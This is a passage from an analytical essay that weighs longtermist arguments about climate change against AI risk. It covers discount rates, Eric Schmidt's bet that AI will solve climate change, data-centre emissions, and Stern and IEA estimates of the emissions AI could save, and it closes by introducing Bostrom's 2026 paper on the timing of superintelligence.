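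Bressler's figures show how many deaths a ranking by extinction risk can leave out. A one-in-1,000 chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people now alive amounts to eight million expected deaths. Ordinary warming could kill that many people, or ten times as many, without bringing humanity close to extinction.

On the same basis, Ord's one-in-ten estimate for AI means 800 million expected deaths, 9 to 47 times as many as from climate change, even if we ignore future generations. But many people dispute that estimate. With the 0.1% risk that Greaves and MacAskill assumed, AI would account for eight million expected deaths, fewer than climate change, and would rank higher only if we counted future generations.

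### How much future harm counts today

Much of the harm from today's emissions will come long after the people responsible have died, so the case for cutting them depends heavily on the discount rate. Economists build the rate from two parts. One reduces the value of future welfare simply because it lies in the future. The other reflects economic growth: if our descendants are richer than we are, losing £100 will hurt them less. The usual formula is:

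discount rate = δ + η × g

Here δ is the discount for time alone, g is the yearly growth in consumption per person, and η measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer.

Nicholas Stern, who led a 2006 review of climate economics for the British government, and William Nordhaus, who later won a Nobel prize for his work on the subject, chose very different values.

| | Stern | Nordhaus |
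|---|---|---|
| Discount for time alone (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Growth per person (g) | 1.3% | about 1.9% |
| Loss of value with wealth (η) | 1 | 1.45 |
| Overall discount rate | 1.4% | about 4.3% |
| Value today of a harm of 100 in 100 years | 25 | 1.5 |

At Stern's discount rate, it is worth spending up to $25 today to prevent $100 of harm a century from now, compared with only $1.50 at Nordhaus's. Largely for this reason, Stern called for immediate deep cuts in emissions, while Nordhaus recommended starting slowly and tightening policy over time.

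Nordhaus chose his rate to match the returns that investors earn. He reasoned that if ordinary investments grow faster than the benefits of cutting emissions, investing the money instead could leave our descendants better off. Stern thought the only good reason to count future people's welfare for less is that they might never exist. His rate of 0.1% a year implies a nearly 10% chance that humanity dies out within a century. Ord's estimate of one in six would raise that rate only to about 0.18%, and the harm of 100 would still be worth 23 today.

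A low discount rate can justify large sacrifices now for small benefits in the far future. In *A Review of the Stern Review* (2007), Nordhaus imagines a flaw in the climate that would reduce consumption by 0.1% every year from 2200, forever. He calculates that, by Stern's method, we should be willing to give up 56% of one year's world consumption to fix it. Nordhaus regards this as absurd, particularly since he expects the people who benefit to be much richer than us. But they would be richer only on average. Someone whose farm turns to desert may be poorer than people are today, and economic growth is then no reason to discount the harm.

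The trillions argument depends on the yearly discount rate, δ, being close to zero, since even a small discount removes almost all the weight of people in the distant future. Anyone who rejects that discount on the grounds that future people count equally must also reject it when assessing climate change.

The discount rate makes a very large difference because warming lasts so long. Most of the carbon dioxide emitted today will leave the air within about 200 years, but 20–35% of it can remain for thousands. Suppose a power station's emissions cause one unit of suffering a year for 10,000 years. The total is 10,000 units with no discount, about 1,000 with Stern's δ, and 67 with Nordhaus's. A longtermist should therefore take this harm about 150 times as seriously as someone who accepts Nordhaus's δ, unless later generations find a way to remove the carbon. Even Greaves and MacAskill's early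 suggestion that we could often ignore the first 100 years of effects would leave most of this harm in the calculation.

Some of the damage may be permanent. Xinhua's *UNEP urges sustained action to cap global warming, avert climate breakdown* (2026) reports UNEP's warning that further warming raises the risk of losing the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets and the Amazon rainforest. Preventing the flooding of coastal cities in the year 2500 is one of the main reasons to act now if the discount rate is near zero, but it has almost no present value at a rate of 4.3%.

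A near-zero discount rate makes both climate change and AI risk more important than anything that benefits only people alive today, such as cheap fossil fuel. It doesn't move climate change above AI in Ord's ranking, because it also makes extinction look worse.

### Where additional effort does most good

Ord's figures estimate how large each risk is. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that they give little information about how easily anyone could reduce a risk or how many people already work on it. Longtermists usually consider all three when advising people on careers and donations. Halstead argues that engineered viruses, AI and nuclear war are "more pressing on the margin because they are so neglected", meaning that one more person or one more pound would achieve more there.

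That argument is reasonable, given how much more money already goes to climate change, but it applies only to additional effort. A town with a well-equipped fire station and no flood defences might sensibly spend its next million pounds on flood defences. That would not mean that fires are harmless or that the town should close the fire station.

Ord's estimate for climate change is also low partly because people are working on the problem. He credits their efforts with some of the fall in expected emissions, and UNEP finds evidence that climate policies have reduced emissions. If governments used the low estimate as a reason to stop this work, the estimate would no longer be accurate. They would also lose time that is hard to recover, since UNEP calculates that every five years of emissions at the present level raises peak warming by about 0.1°C.

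Governments usually don't have to choose between addressing climate change and addressing AI risk. A carbon tax raises money, and a rule that closes coal plants doesn't take researchers away from AI safety. A rich country that cuts its emissions also reduces the harm it does to other people. The duty to reduce that harm is stronger than the duty to choose the best charity, so funding AI research wouldn't excuse a country for flooding its neighbours.

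If Ord's estimates are roughly right, the low probability that climate change will cause extinction is a good reason for a young scientist to work on AI safety instead, but it gives a government no reason to cut emissions more slowly. The case for slower cuts depends on the other claim in premise 5, that AI will solve climate change.

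## Eric Schmidt's bet that AI will solve climate change

The best-known statement of the claim that AI will solve climate change comes from Eric Schmidt, Google's chief executive from 2001 to 2011. He made it at a summit on AI and energy hosted by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank. SCSP's *Memo to the President on AI & Energy* (2024) dates the summit to 26 September 2024, and news outlets reported the remark widely in October.

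### What Schmidt said

The interviewer asked Schmidt whether it was possible to meet AI's energy demand and still keep pace with climate goals. According to ITPro's *'We're not going to hit the climate goals anyway'*, he replied that the world would miss those goals anyway because "we're not organized to do it". He accepted that AI's energy needs would be a problem, but said, "I'd rather bet on AI solving the problem than constraining it".

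Schmidt had already mentioned ways to reduce the strain, such as better batteries and smaller losses from power lines, but predicted that AI's "enormous needs" would swamp them all. He didn't think conservation would be enough. He expected companies to use energy more efficiently anyway, to avoid large power bills.

Schmidt said nothing about trillions of future people, and he didn't tell governments to stop cutting emissions. He argued only against limiting AI for the sake of the climate. Premise 5 needs a bolder claim, that we can rely on AI instead of cutting emissions. The two claims share three assumptions:

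- The world will miss its climate targets whatever happens to AI.
- Limits on AI would prevent or delay a solution.
- The solution will arrive in time, and people will put it to use.

### What other AI leaders expect

Two days before the summit, Fortune (2024) quoted an essay by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which lists "fixing the climate", a space colony and the discovery of all of physics as "astounding triumphs" that he expects eventually. In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman (2025) doesn't mention the climate, but he predicts that energy will become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s, which would help the climate only if the energy were clean.

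Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is more specific. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, he expects AI to improve clean energy, machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, and lab-grown meat. Jacobin's *Could AI Fix Climate Change?* (2026) quotes this list as the basis for his hopes, but leaves out the next sentence, in which Amodei says that technology isn't the only obstacle and that "human societal factors are important". He predicts that AI will make limiting climate change much cheaper and less disruptive, which would remove many of the objections to it.

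Jacobin lists several other versions of this bet. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wonders whether AI might design the "perfect battery". The investor Reid Hoffman thinks it could help engineers develop fusion power. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the research group Google Brain, thinks it could improve the science of cooling the Earth by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The particles would offset some of the warming without removing the carbon dioxide that causes it, so the warming would return if people stopped spraying.

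In September 2026, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the journalist Ezra Klein that in four or five years "we're going to use a lot more fossil fuel". He still advised anyone who wants a sustainable future to "lean into AI". He named solar, nuclear and hydroelectric power as possible solutions but didn't say which he expected to succeed. That same month, Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026) made an investor's case for much the same bet.

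None of these predictions includes a date by which emissions will fall. That is understandable, since nobody can describe an invention that doesn't exist yet, but it means that no year of disappointing emissions could show that the bet had failed.

### Why a missed target is no reason to stop

Schmidt was probably right about the targets. Even in UNEP's most hopeful scenario, warming passes the 1.5°C that governments hoped not to exceed.

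But 1.5°C is a limit that governments chose, and the harm keeps increasing beyond it. Warming rises roughly in proportion to the total carbon dioxide people have emitted, so each further tonne adds about as much warming as the one before. Cutting emissions is therefore still worthwhile even if the world misses the target, because less warming does less damage.

Schmidt's explanation for the missed targets also counts against his bet. If governments aren't organised enough to use the solar panels, wind turbines and heat pumps they already have, they may not be organised enough to use what AI invents. Amodei gives the best answer, which is that new technology could become so cheap that people would buy it without a push from government. This might well happen with batteries. It is much less likely with carbon removal, which costs money and, unless a government pays for it, gives the buyer nothing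 to use or sell.

### How much AI itself emits

Most forecasts of AI's energy use are forecasts for data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models and also run much of the rest of the internet. In *Eric Schmidt: big tech should power its own AI ambitions* (2026), a commentary for Fortune, Schmidt cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory projection that data centres could use up to 12% of American electricity by 2028, more than three times their share in 2024. He also cites an analysis finding that up to half the capacity due in 2026 would probably be late, so demand may not reach the highest projections on schedule.

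Estimates of emissions vary with what they cover. ITPro reports a forecast by the bank Morgan Stanley that the industry would emit a total of 2.5 billion tonnes by 2030, or about 0.4 billion tonnes a year. This is three times as much as it would emit without generative AI (the kind that produces text and images). Nelder (2026), in *TT#15*, draws on research by Will Alpine and colleagues, who estimate that the data centres planned in the United States alone could add up to 662 million tonnes a year, equal to 45% of the whole American power industry's emissions. Their estimate assumes that companies build what they have planned.

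The companies' own reports show the same trend. According to Elsayed-Ali (2025), by February 2025 Google's emissions had risen by 48% since 2019 and Microsoft's by 29% since 2020, largely because of data centres. Both companies also advertise their use of AI to help the environment.

Altman says that an average ChatGPT query uses only 0.34 watt-hours of electricity, about what an oven uses in a little over a second. At that rate, a billion queries a day would need about 14 megawatts of continuous power. But in September 2025 he said that OpenAI wanted a factory able to produce a gigawatt of AI infrastructure every week. Each week's output would need about 70 times as much power as those billion daily queries. Companies need that capacity to train new models and to run tasks that take far longer than a typical query.

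Schmidt's hope that power bills will encourage efficiency has a similar problem. Altman estimates that the price of a given level of AI falls about tenfold each year, and says that lower prices "lead to much more use". If a task takes a tenth of the electricity but people run 20 times as many tasks, total electricity use doubles.

The effect on the climate is still small compared with everything else people burn. The IPCC's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by about 0.45°C, so:

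added warming = 0.45°C × (tonnes emitted ÷ 1,000 billion)

| | Carbon dioxide per year | Total over ten years | Added warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres, at a round figure | 0.5 billion tonnes | 5 billion tonnes | 0.002°C |
| Planned American data centres, highest estimate | 0.66 billion tonnes | 6.6 billion tonnes | 0.003°C |
| The whole world | 40 billion tonnes | 400 billion tonnes | 0.18°C |

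Ten years of data-centre emissions would total five billion tonnes, which the world emits every six or seven weeks at present rates. They would therefore bring any given level of warming forward by less than two months.

They are still harmful. Bressler's two scenarios for deaths from changes in temperature differ by 1.7°C and 74 million deaths by 2100. At that average rate, 0.002°C would mean roughly 100,000 deaths. The rate is crude, and probably too high if the world stays near his cooler scenario, but few industries could dismiss even 10,000 deaths. At the same rate, ten years of global emissions would cause about eight million deaths.

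The footprint could also grow. A gigawatt of gas power running all year emits about 3.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. If Altman's factory existed and all its output ran on gas, each year of production would add about 180 million tonnes to annual emissions. The added emissions would exceed the half a billion tonnes in the table after three years and reach a tenth of what the world emits now after about 22.

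### Whether limits on AI would prevent a solution

Data centres emit half a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, about 1.25% of the world total. This supports Schmidt's argument against limiting AI, because AI would lower total emissions if it cut more than that elsewhere.

But governments could limit AI's emissions without giving up AI. They could require new data centres to run on clean power, charge them for their carbon, or have them use less electricity when the grid is short. These rules might raise costs and delay some projects, but most of the industry would remain. To defend his bet against them, Schmidt would have to show that the AI lost through higher costs would have saved more carbon than the rules do.

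Schmidt's own think tank, SCSP, takes a more conditional view. It suggests that AI's demand for power could speed up the move to clean energy, because technology companies would pay for new kinds of power plant, such as advanced geothermal. It says this will happen "if we are proactive" about changing the energy system. Schmidt had said we are not organised, but SCSP recommends a plan for getting organised: a modern grid, new rules for nuclear reactors and public money for early research.

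In *Eric Schmidt's Risky Bet on AI and Climate Change*, Marcus objects that Schmidt does not distinguish between different kinds of AI. The large language models behind chatbots use most of the power, but Marcus expects more help with climate change from specialised systems, which receive much less money. He quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich: "LLMs are not the AI we need to address climate change".

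Part of this objection is out of date. Marcus wrote in 2024 that generative AI couldn't reason reliably about simple river-crossing puzzles and that almost all its benefits were only promises. Two years later, Jacobin, a magazine critical of the industry, accepts that AI outperforms people on some of the hardest tests anyone has set. A general model that can reason about chemistry and write its own simulations could plausibly contribute to battery research. But Marcus's point about priorities still applies. Most uses of AI have nothing to do with the climate, and limiting one of them, such as video generation, would hardly delay a better battery. Someone who wanted to bet on AI solving climate change would use the electricity for that problem first.

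Marcus also thinks that society, not a few billionaires, should decide whether to place the bet. Farmers in hot countries and people not yet born would lose most from it, and neither group has any say in where companies build data centres.

On Ord's estimates, if rushing to build AI that could solve climate change raised the existential risk from AI from 10% to just 10.1%, the increase would cancel out the benefit of eliminating the existential risk from climate change. Longtermists who accept those estimates should want AI to help with the climate, but they shouldn't want companies to build more powerful AI faster for that reason.

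### Relying on AI instead of cutting emissions

The greater danger is that governments will rely on a future invention instead of cutting emissions now.

Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Without help from AI, it can reduce that figure by 1.33 billion tonnes each year, which would bring emissions to zero in 30 years. If AI delivers better technology in ten years, the world can reduce the figure by 2 billion tonnes each year from then on. Governments can either start cutting now or wait ten years to see what AI produces.

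| Further warming before emissions reach zero | AI delivers after ten years | AI doesn't deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Start cutting now | 0.23°C | 0.27°C |
| Wait ten years | 0.36°C | 0.45°C |

Starting now leads to less warming whether or not AI succeeds. It avoids 0.18°C if AI fails and 0.13°C if AI succeeds, so even someone certain that AI will succeed can expect nearly three-quarters of the benefit. In this example, AI's success avoids 0.04°C of warming if the world has already started and 0.09°C if it has waited. The data centres' ten-year footprint adds 0.002°C.

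A defender of waiting could reply that the example ignores cost, and that paying today's prices makes little sense if AI will make clean technology much cheaper. That is a fair reason to postpone the most expensive cuts, perhaps in aviation, but not to keep a coal plant open where solar power already costs less. Early purchases also help make new technology cheaper, because manufacturers learn from each factory they build.

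Governments that wait, hoping carbon removal can later undo the damage, would be adding to a task that may already be too large. Jacobin points out that recent climate models already rely on carbon removal growing about a thousandfold in two or three decades. In the example, waiting adds 290 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide even if the bet on AI succeeds. That is about seven years of emissions at the present rate, and someone would have to pay to remove it all. Removal also couldn't bring back the people who died in the meantime, or quickly rebuild an ice sheet.

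Someone who counts future people as much as present ones has the most reason to refuse this bet. If it fails, hundreds of later generations will live with the warming after the people who placed the bet have enjoyed the cheaper energy.

### Whether the solution would come too late

In *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) argue that there is little reason to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) before it is too late for the climate. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. They add that the race to build it could meanwhile hasten catastrophic warming.

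Hattiangadi and colleagues are responding to a forecast by Alan Chan and colleagues that AI research will be fully automated by 2028 and will lead quickly to superhuman AI. They object that progress depends on many things, including chips, data and model design, any of which could become a bottleneck. AGI might also need discoveries in cognitive science that nobody has made. They ask why we should expect machines to work out how to build machines more intelligent than people when people don't know how to do it. They call the expectation that AGI will come soon "baseless".

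That conclusion is too strong. If nobody has a precise plan for AGI, its arrival is uncertain but not necessarily unlikely. People have also built machines that do what their makers can't. For example, biologists worked for decades on predicting the structures of proteins, which AI can now do.

Recent progress makes it harder to confidently rule out AGI within a few years. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, writes that AI has advanced "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. His company benefits when its products sound powerful, but he also asks the industry, including his own company, to slow down so that safety work can keep up, which makes the claim less likely to be marketing. Progress could still hit a bottleneck, and skill at improving software may not carry over to building power plants. Even so, climate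 planning should now allow for the possibility of AGI within a few years without depending on it.

Hattiangadi and colleagues also say that Amodei wants to pace AI so that it can safely bring benefits, including a solution to the climate crisis. He linked AI to the climate in the earlier essay, but the benefits he lists at the start of this one are cures for disease, economic growth, abundance and a revival of democracy.

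Their doubts about relying on AI apply even if AGI arrives soon. Suppose it arrives at the end of 2030 and immediately designs a cheap replacement for every use of fossil fuel. By then, four more years of emissions at the present rate would have added about 0.07°C of warming. If building the replacements took another 20 years, with emissions falling steadily to zero, those emissions would add a further 0.18°C. Most of the warming would therefore come after the invention, while people were getting permits, digging mines, training workers and replacing boilers. AI might speed up some of that work, particularly if robots can do it, but it can't make a government approve a power line or a family replace its car.

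"Too late" is also a misleading description of the problem. Hattiangadi and colleagues write that the world must cut emissions by 18% before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. AGI is unlikely to achieve that, but an invention in 2040 would still prevent the warming that would otherwise follow, just as emissions cuts made after the world passes 1.5°C will. Passing a tipping point could do lasting damage, and scientists don't know exactly where those points lie, which is a reason to reduce emissions at every stage with whatever technology is available.

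### Schmidt's financial interest

Schmidt stands to gain if governments don't restrict AI. In 2024, Marcus drew attention to Schmidt's large stake in companies that build AI. Goldman (2025) notes in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt's AI Expo serves up visions of war* that Schmidt also co-founded and chairs the think tank that hosted the summit.

His interest has since become more direct. Blum (2026), in *Google ex-CEO Eric Schmidt jumps into the AI data center business*, reports that Schmidt chairs and co-founded Bolt, a company that plans to build data centres with their own power supply in West Texas. Bolt has raised $150 million, a third of it from a landowner with a long history in oil and gas. Bolt plans to start with one gigawatt of gas power and grow to ten, adding wind, solar, batteries and eventually nuclear power. Schmidt told Blum that he wants to minimise the effect on the climate.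 In his Fortune commentary two months later, he urged technology companies to build data centres beside their own power sources, as Bolt plans to do. He discussed household bills and competition with other countries but didn't mention the climate.

Schmidt's financial interest doesn't show that he is wrong. Blum reported on Bolt more than a year after the summit, and many people with no stake in AI also expect it to help with clean energy. Readers can easily check Schmidt's claim that the world will miss its targets against UNEP's figures. But his financial interest matters for his prediction that AI will solve the problem, because he gave no mechanism or date and anyone who accepts it is relying on his judgement. Bolt will also provide some evidence, since its gas plants will start emitting carbon dioxide straight away, while the change to clean power depends on decisions that the company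 has yet to make.

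## Two estimates of how much AI could cut emissions

Two groups have estimated how much AI could cut emissions in 2035, a figure Schmidt didn't give. The economist Nicholas Stern co-wrote the higher estimate. The lower one comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy.

### Stern's estimate for electricity, food and cars

Stern, Romani and colleagues (2025), in *Green and intelligent*, estimate that AI could reduce emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 GtCO2e a year by 2035. They studied three sectors that together produce about half of the world's emissions.

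| Sector | Emissions in 2023 (GtCO2e) | Assumed effect of AI by 2035 | Saving in 2035 (GtCO2e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 15.3 | Solar and wind farms deliver up to 20% more power from the same equipment | 1.8 |
| Meat and dairy | 8.7 | Substitutes reach 18–50% of the market, compared with 8–14% otherwise | 0.9–3.0 |
| Cars and other light vehicles | 3.2 | More people share vehicles, and the electric share rises by 25–28 percentage points | 0.5–0.6 |

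Stern and colleagues estimate how far a clean technology will spread by rating how affordable, appealing and easy to get it is. They combine the ratings into a score and use a curve to convert the score into a market share. The curve is S-shaped because new technologies usually spread slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. They do this with and without AI's help, and use the difference in market share to calculate the emissions saved. For example, if AI found a plant protein that melted like cheese, vegan cheese would get a better rating and a larger predicted market share.

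The result therefore depends on how much the researchers think AI would improve each rating. Other people can't easily check those judgements, because the data are available only on request.

The food estimate is the least certain, and it accounts for more than half of the total saving (3.0 of 5.4 GtCO2e). It requires AI to make substitutes as cheap as meat and dairy in every category, and people to choose them for 27% to 50% of what they eat from those categories.

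The estimate for electricity is also optimistic. The extra power would have to come from running the equipment better or from using electricity that grids now waste, because software can't increase the wind. If AI achieved a 10% gain instead of 20%, the electricity saving would fall by roughly half, and the lower total would drop from 3.2 to about 2.3 GtCO2e.

### The IEA's estimate for existing uses

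The IEA estimates in *AI and climate change*, part of its April 2025 report *Energy and AI*, that uses of AI that already exist could cut carbon dioxide emissions by 1.4 billion tonnes in 2035 if industry, transport and buildings adopted them widely.

Each use saves a modest amount. A better mix of fuels can make cement production over 2% more energy-efficient, better routes and driving can save 5–10% of a vehicle's fuel, and automatic control of heating and cooling can save about 10% of a building's energy. The IEA took savings like these from case studies and scaled them up to whole sectors. This probably overstates the savings somewhat, since the companies that try a new tool first are often the ones with the most to gain from it.

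*Key Questions on Energy and AI* (Spencer and Singh, 2026), the IEA's update, gives the same potential in units of energy. Existing uses of AI could save 13.5 exajoules a year by 2035, which is slightly more than Indonesia uses now and about 3% of the about 450 exajoules the world uses.

The IEA leaves these savings out of the scenarios in its *World Energy Outlook*, its main forecast, but includes the electricity that data centres will need. It is much more confident that companies will build data centres than that other industries will use AI to save this much energy.

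### How much difference the savings would make

The table compares both estimates with the 58.4 GtCO2e that the world emitted in 2025.

| | Saving in 2035 | Share of 2025 world emissions | Data-centre emissions in 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stern and colleagues | 3.2–5.4 GtCO2e | 5–9% | 0.4–1.6 GtCO2e |
| IEA | 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 | 2.4% | 0.35–0.5 billion tonnes of CO2 |

The IEA's percentage is higher if we count only emissions from energy. The agency estimates that AI could cut these by around 5% in 2035, according to Axios' *Fears of AI speeding up climate change "overstated"* (2025).

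In both studies, the potential savings are at least twice the emissions from data centres. The IEA counts only emissions from the electricity that data centres use, not those from making chips and constructing buildings.

The two estimates overlap very little, because most of Stern's savings come from power generation and food, while the IEA's come from energy use. Adding them would count some savings from cars twice, and even then the total would be only 8–12% of world emissions.

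These savings are worthwhile, since even the IEA's figure is more than Japan emits in a year. But UNEP's most optimistic scenario requires a cut of about 26 GtCO2e between 2025 and 2035. Stern's estimated savings would provide between an eighth and a fifth of that cut, and the IEA's about a twentieth.

The effect on temperature would be small too. If AI saved 1.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide every year from 2035 to 2100, it would avoid about 0.04°C of warming. The savings Stern estimates would avoid roughly 0.09 to 0.16°C, while current policies lead to 2.8°C of warming. In an article for the Italian energy website RiEnergia, IEA analysts conclude that fears of AI greatly worsening climate change are overstated, as are hopes that it will solve the emissions problem alone.

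### What AI has achieved in practice

One of the best-designed tests of AI's climate benefits concerns contrails, the ice clouds that form behind aircraft and trap heat. AI can predict where contrails will form, so that planes can avoid those areas. Google, American Airlines and the climate organisation Breakthrough Energy tested this on 70 flights in 2023. GreenAir News reports that the planes produced 54% fewer contrails but burned 2% more fuel. Staff had to select the flights by hand, which would be impractical for a whole airline.

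The next trial, in early 2025, put the forecasts into the airline's normal planning software. According to R&D World, it covered 2,400 transatlantic flights. The researchers randomly split city-to-city routes into two groups. For flights in one group, the software offered a contrail-avoiding plan, which dispatchers (the staff who plan flights) and pilots could accept or refuse. Satellite images then showed where contrails had formed. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) gives the results.

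| | Number of flights | Fewer contrails than the control group |
|---|---|---|
| All flights with the option to avoid contrails | 1,232 | 11.6% |
| Flights that followed the plan | 112 | 62% |

Fuel use showed no statistically significant difference. The 11.6% is the more reliable measure of what the system achieved, because random assignment made the two groups comparable. On the 112 flights, dispatchers and pilots chose to follow the plan, perhaps because the weather or the traffic made it easy. The 62% gives an idea of what might be possible if more flights took part.

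One referee accepted the contrail count but not the estimate of avoided warming, which relied on average conditions instead of each day's weather. The researchers then added an estimate based on weather forecasts. For the 112 flights, the estimated reduction in warming was 69% with the original method and 83% with the new one. Another referee objected that humidity, which largely determines whether contrails last, is hard to predict a day ahead.

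No airline has yet shown that this works across its whole network. *The Cost of Contrail Management* describes a simulation of about 85,000 American Airlines flights in which avoidance cut contrail warming by 73% and increased total fuel use by 0.11%. A follow-up trial, Operation Blue Skies, will test the method in oceanic airspace, according to the British aerospace institute ATI. Even if the trial succeeds, avoiding contrails won't reduce carbon dioxide emissions, because the planes will burn at least as much fuel.

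Spencer and Singh describe several other uses of AI in the energy industry:

- **Grid forecasting:** In Chile, a model that is up to 15% more accurate than earlier standards has helped the grid use more wind power and waste less.
- **Heating and cooling:** In eight European countries, AI adjusts 1.5 million devices in 250,000 buildings, which can lower demand by two gigawatts when the grid is under strain.
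- **Battery materials:** An American laboratory used AI to predict the properties of materials 1,500 times faster than the usual calculations allow. One candidate might reduce the lithium in a battery by about 70%.

The European system already operates on a large scale and can shift or reduce two gigawatts of demand at busy times, but that figure doesn't measure how much carbon dioxide the system saves over a year. The battery result is a promising candidate that manufacturers would still have to turn into a product. Spencer and Singh say that most successes so far are individual case studies.

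### The evidence behind industry claims

Technology companies have made larger claims on weaker evidence. In late 2023, Google began saying that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. An opinion article co-written by Google's chief sustainability officer helped spread the figure, according to SEJ's *Big Tech Says Generative AI Will Save the Planet, Without Much Proof*. In *The AI Climate Hoax*, a report for campaign groups, Joshi (2026) traced the 5–10% figure to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had based it on "experience with clients".

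Joshi examined 154 claims about AI's climate benefits in eight sources from Google, Microsoft, the IEA and Stern's team. Only 26% of the claims cited published academic research, and 36% cited nothing. Even the IEA sometimes relied on poor sources. For example, its claim that AI could avoid up to half of the waste in construction materials came from the website of a company that estimates building costs.

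Some claims also credit AI with emissions cuts that come from other technology. Google reported that its solar mapping tool would help partners avoid six million tonnes of emissions in 2024. Joshi found in the footnotes that this was the total saving from the solar panels, many of which people might have installed without the tool.

A badly sourced claim can still be true. Stern and colleagues criticise Google's figure because it comes from sellers of AI who didn't fully disclose their methods, but their own estimate of 5–9% is close to it. The similarity doesn't confirm Google's figure, because Stern's estimate is for a date five years later and much of its upper end depends on people giving up meat and dairy. Joshi's count shows how carelessly people have argued for AI's benefits, but it doesn't measure the benefits themselves.

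He also found, more usefully for policy, that 150 of the 154 claims concern specialised or older kinds of AI. Only four concern general chatbots, which use much more energy. This supports Marcus's objection that the kinds of AI that use most of the power are not the ones that help most with the climate. If so, we could have most of the emissions savings without most of the data centres, and it is misleading to compare the total emissions AI saves with the total it produces.

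But the separation isn't complete. Joshi counted narrow uses of generative AI, such as a chatbot trained only on climate reports, as traditional AI. Spencer and Singh agree that specialised models usually need far less energy, but point out that advances in chatbots have also improved the models that predict materials' properties. Engineers also increasingly use general models in their work.

### Rebound effects and oil extraction

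When AI gets cheaper, people use more of it. The same can happen with anything AI makes cheaper or more convenient, such as driving. Economists call this a rebound effect. Suppose AI cuts the fuel cars need per kilometre by 10%. If people then drive 5% further, total fuel use falls by only 5.5%. If they drive 12% further, fuel use rises slightly.

The IEA warns that rebound effects could cancel the savings, for instance if self-driving cars draw people away from trains and buses. Stern and colleagues leave out rebound effects. They say the savings would probably be larger if they counted helpful effects, such as using the saved energy to capture carbon, but they don't show whether these would outweigh the harmful effects.

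AI could also increase energy use by speeding up economic growth. Spencer and Singh estimate that this growth would add 6 to 19 exajoules to yearly demand by 2035, compared with their estimated savings of 13.5 exajoules. They don't calculate a net effect, because some of the figures are much less certain than others. But the added demand could plausibly offset anywhere from less than half of the savings to more than all of them. The effect on the climate would depend on whether the extra energy came from fossil fuels.

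AI can help oil and gas companies find methane leaks, which reduces emissions, but Joshi notes that they also use it to find and extract more fuel. He doesn't estimate the effect, and Stern and colleagues didn't consider AI's effects on high-emission activities. The world burns about 100 million barrels of oil a day, and each barrel releases roughly 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If AI led people to burn just 1% more oil, the extra emissions would be about 0.15 billion tonnes a year, a tenth of the savings in the IEA's estimate.

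### Obstacles to using AI

The IEA says there is "currently no momentum" that would ensure the widespread adoption its estimate requires, and that the effect could be marginal even in 2035. One obstacle is that AI can't adjust equipment that has no sensors or network connection. Only about 43% of the world's electricity meters and 10–15% of its gas meters are smart meters.

Others come from the way governments regulate energy companies. In many places, a utility earns a fixed return on the money it invests in equipment. If the return is 8%, a utility that builds a power line for £100 million earns £8 million a year. If it instead spends £5 million on software that makes the line unnecessary, it earns only £400,000 a year, even if it can count the software as an investment. A more intelligent model wouldn't change that incentive, but a regulator could, by letting the utility keep part of what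 it saves.

Stern accepts that AI won't cut emissions by itself. In a press release from Systemiq, the consultancy that worked on the study, he warned that without active public policy, companies may have little commercial reason to use AI in these ways.

Better AI would remove some obstacles. Energy companies told the IEA that their biggest problem was a lack of digital skills, and a system that could install and run itself would need fewer specialists. But people would still have to act on its output. In the contrail trial, the software suggested ways for over 1,200 flights to avoid contrails, and about nine in ten flights didn't follow them. According to the newsletter Blue Lines, the remaining work is persuading dispatchers.

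### Could stronger AI do much more?

Defenders of Schmidt's bet can reply that these estimates are based on the AI of 2024 and early 2025, which was much weaker than today's. The IEA excludes any breakthrough that AI might make in the next decade. Stern and colleagues include some new discoveries, such as better proteins and cheaper batteries, but not a new source of energy or a cheap way to remove carbon dioxide from the air. So neither estimate is an upper limit on what AI could achieve.

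Stern and colleagues cite an IEA estimate that almost half of the emissions cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050 will come from technologies still at the prototype or demonstration stage. AI has made some kinds of research much faster. They point to AlphaFold, which predicted the structures of 200 million proteins, and GNoME, which identified more than two million possible crystals, some of which might be useful in batteries or solar panels.

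But a technology with a prototype has already been invented, and the remaining work of producing and selling it is slower. The first practical silicon solar cell dates from 1954, but solar power didn't reach 1% of the world's electricity until about 2015. AI might have shortened the early research and suggested better ways to run a factory, but people would still have had to build the factories.

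Robots could eventually do some of that building. Spencer and Singh report that investment in robots is growing fast, but that some general-purpose models run for only one or two hours on a charge. To work a full shift, these robots would need batteries that store about twice as much energy for their weight, which would take around ten years to develop at the present rate of improvement. Stronger AI might find such a battery sooner. This possibility is the best reason to expect progress to speed up, because each advance could help with the next.

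The evidence so far suggests that AI will speed up research, but it doesn't show that emissions will fall equally fast. To eliminate the world's present emissions, AI would have to cut about 40 times as much as the IEA expects from existing uses. A breakthrough such as cheap fusion power could make a large part of that cut possible, but the reductions would begin only when new power stations replaced old ones.

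## Bostrom's 2026 case for speed on behalf of people alive today

Caution about AI could delay benefits for people alive today as well as for later generations. Bostrom concluded in 2003 that later generations gain far more from safety than from speed. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a working paper from February 2026, he considers only people living now and asks when superintelligence should arrive for their sake. He finds that an early launch is often best for them, even if it might well kill everyone.

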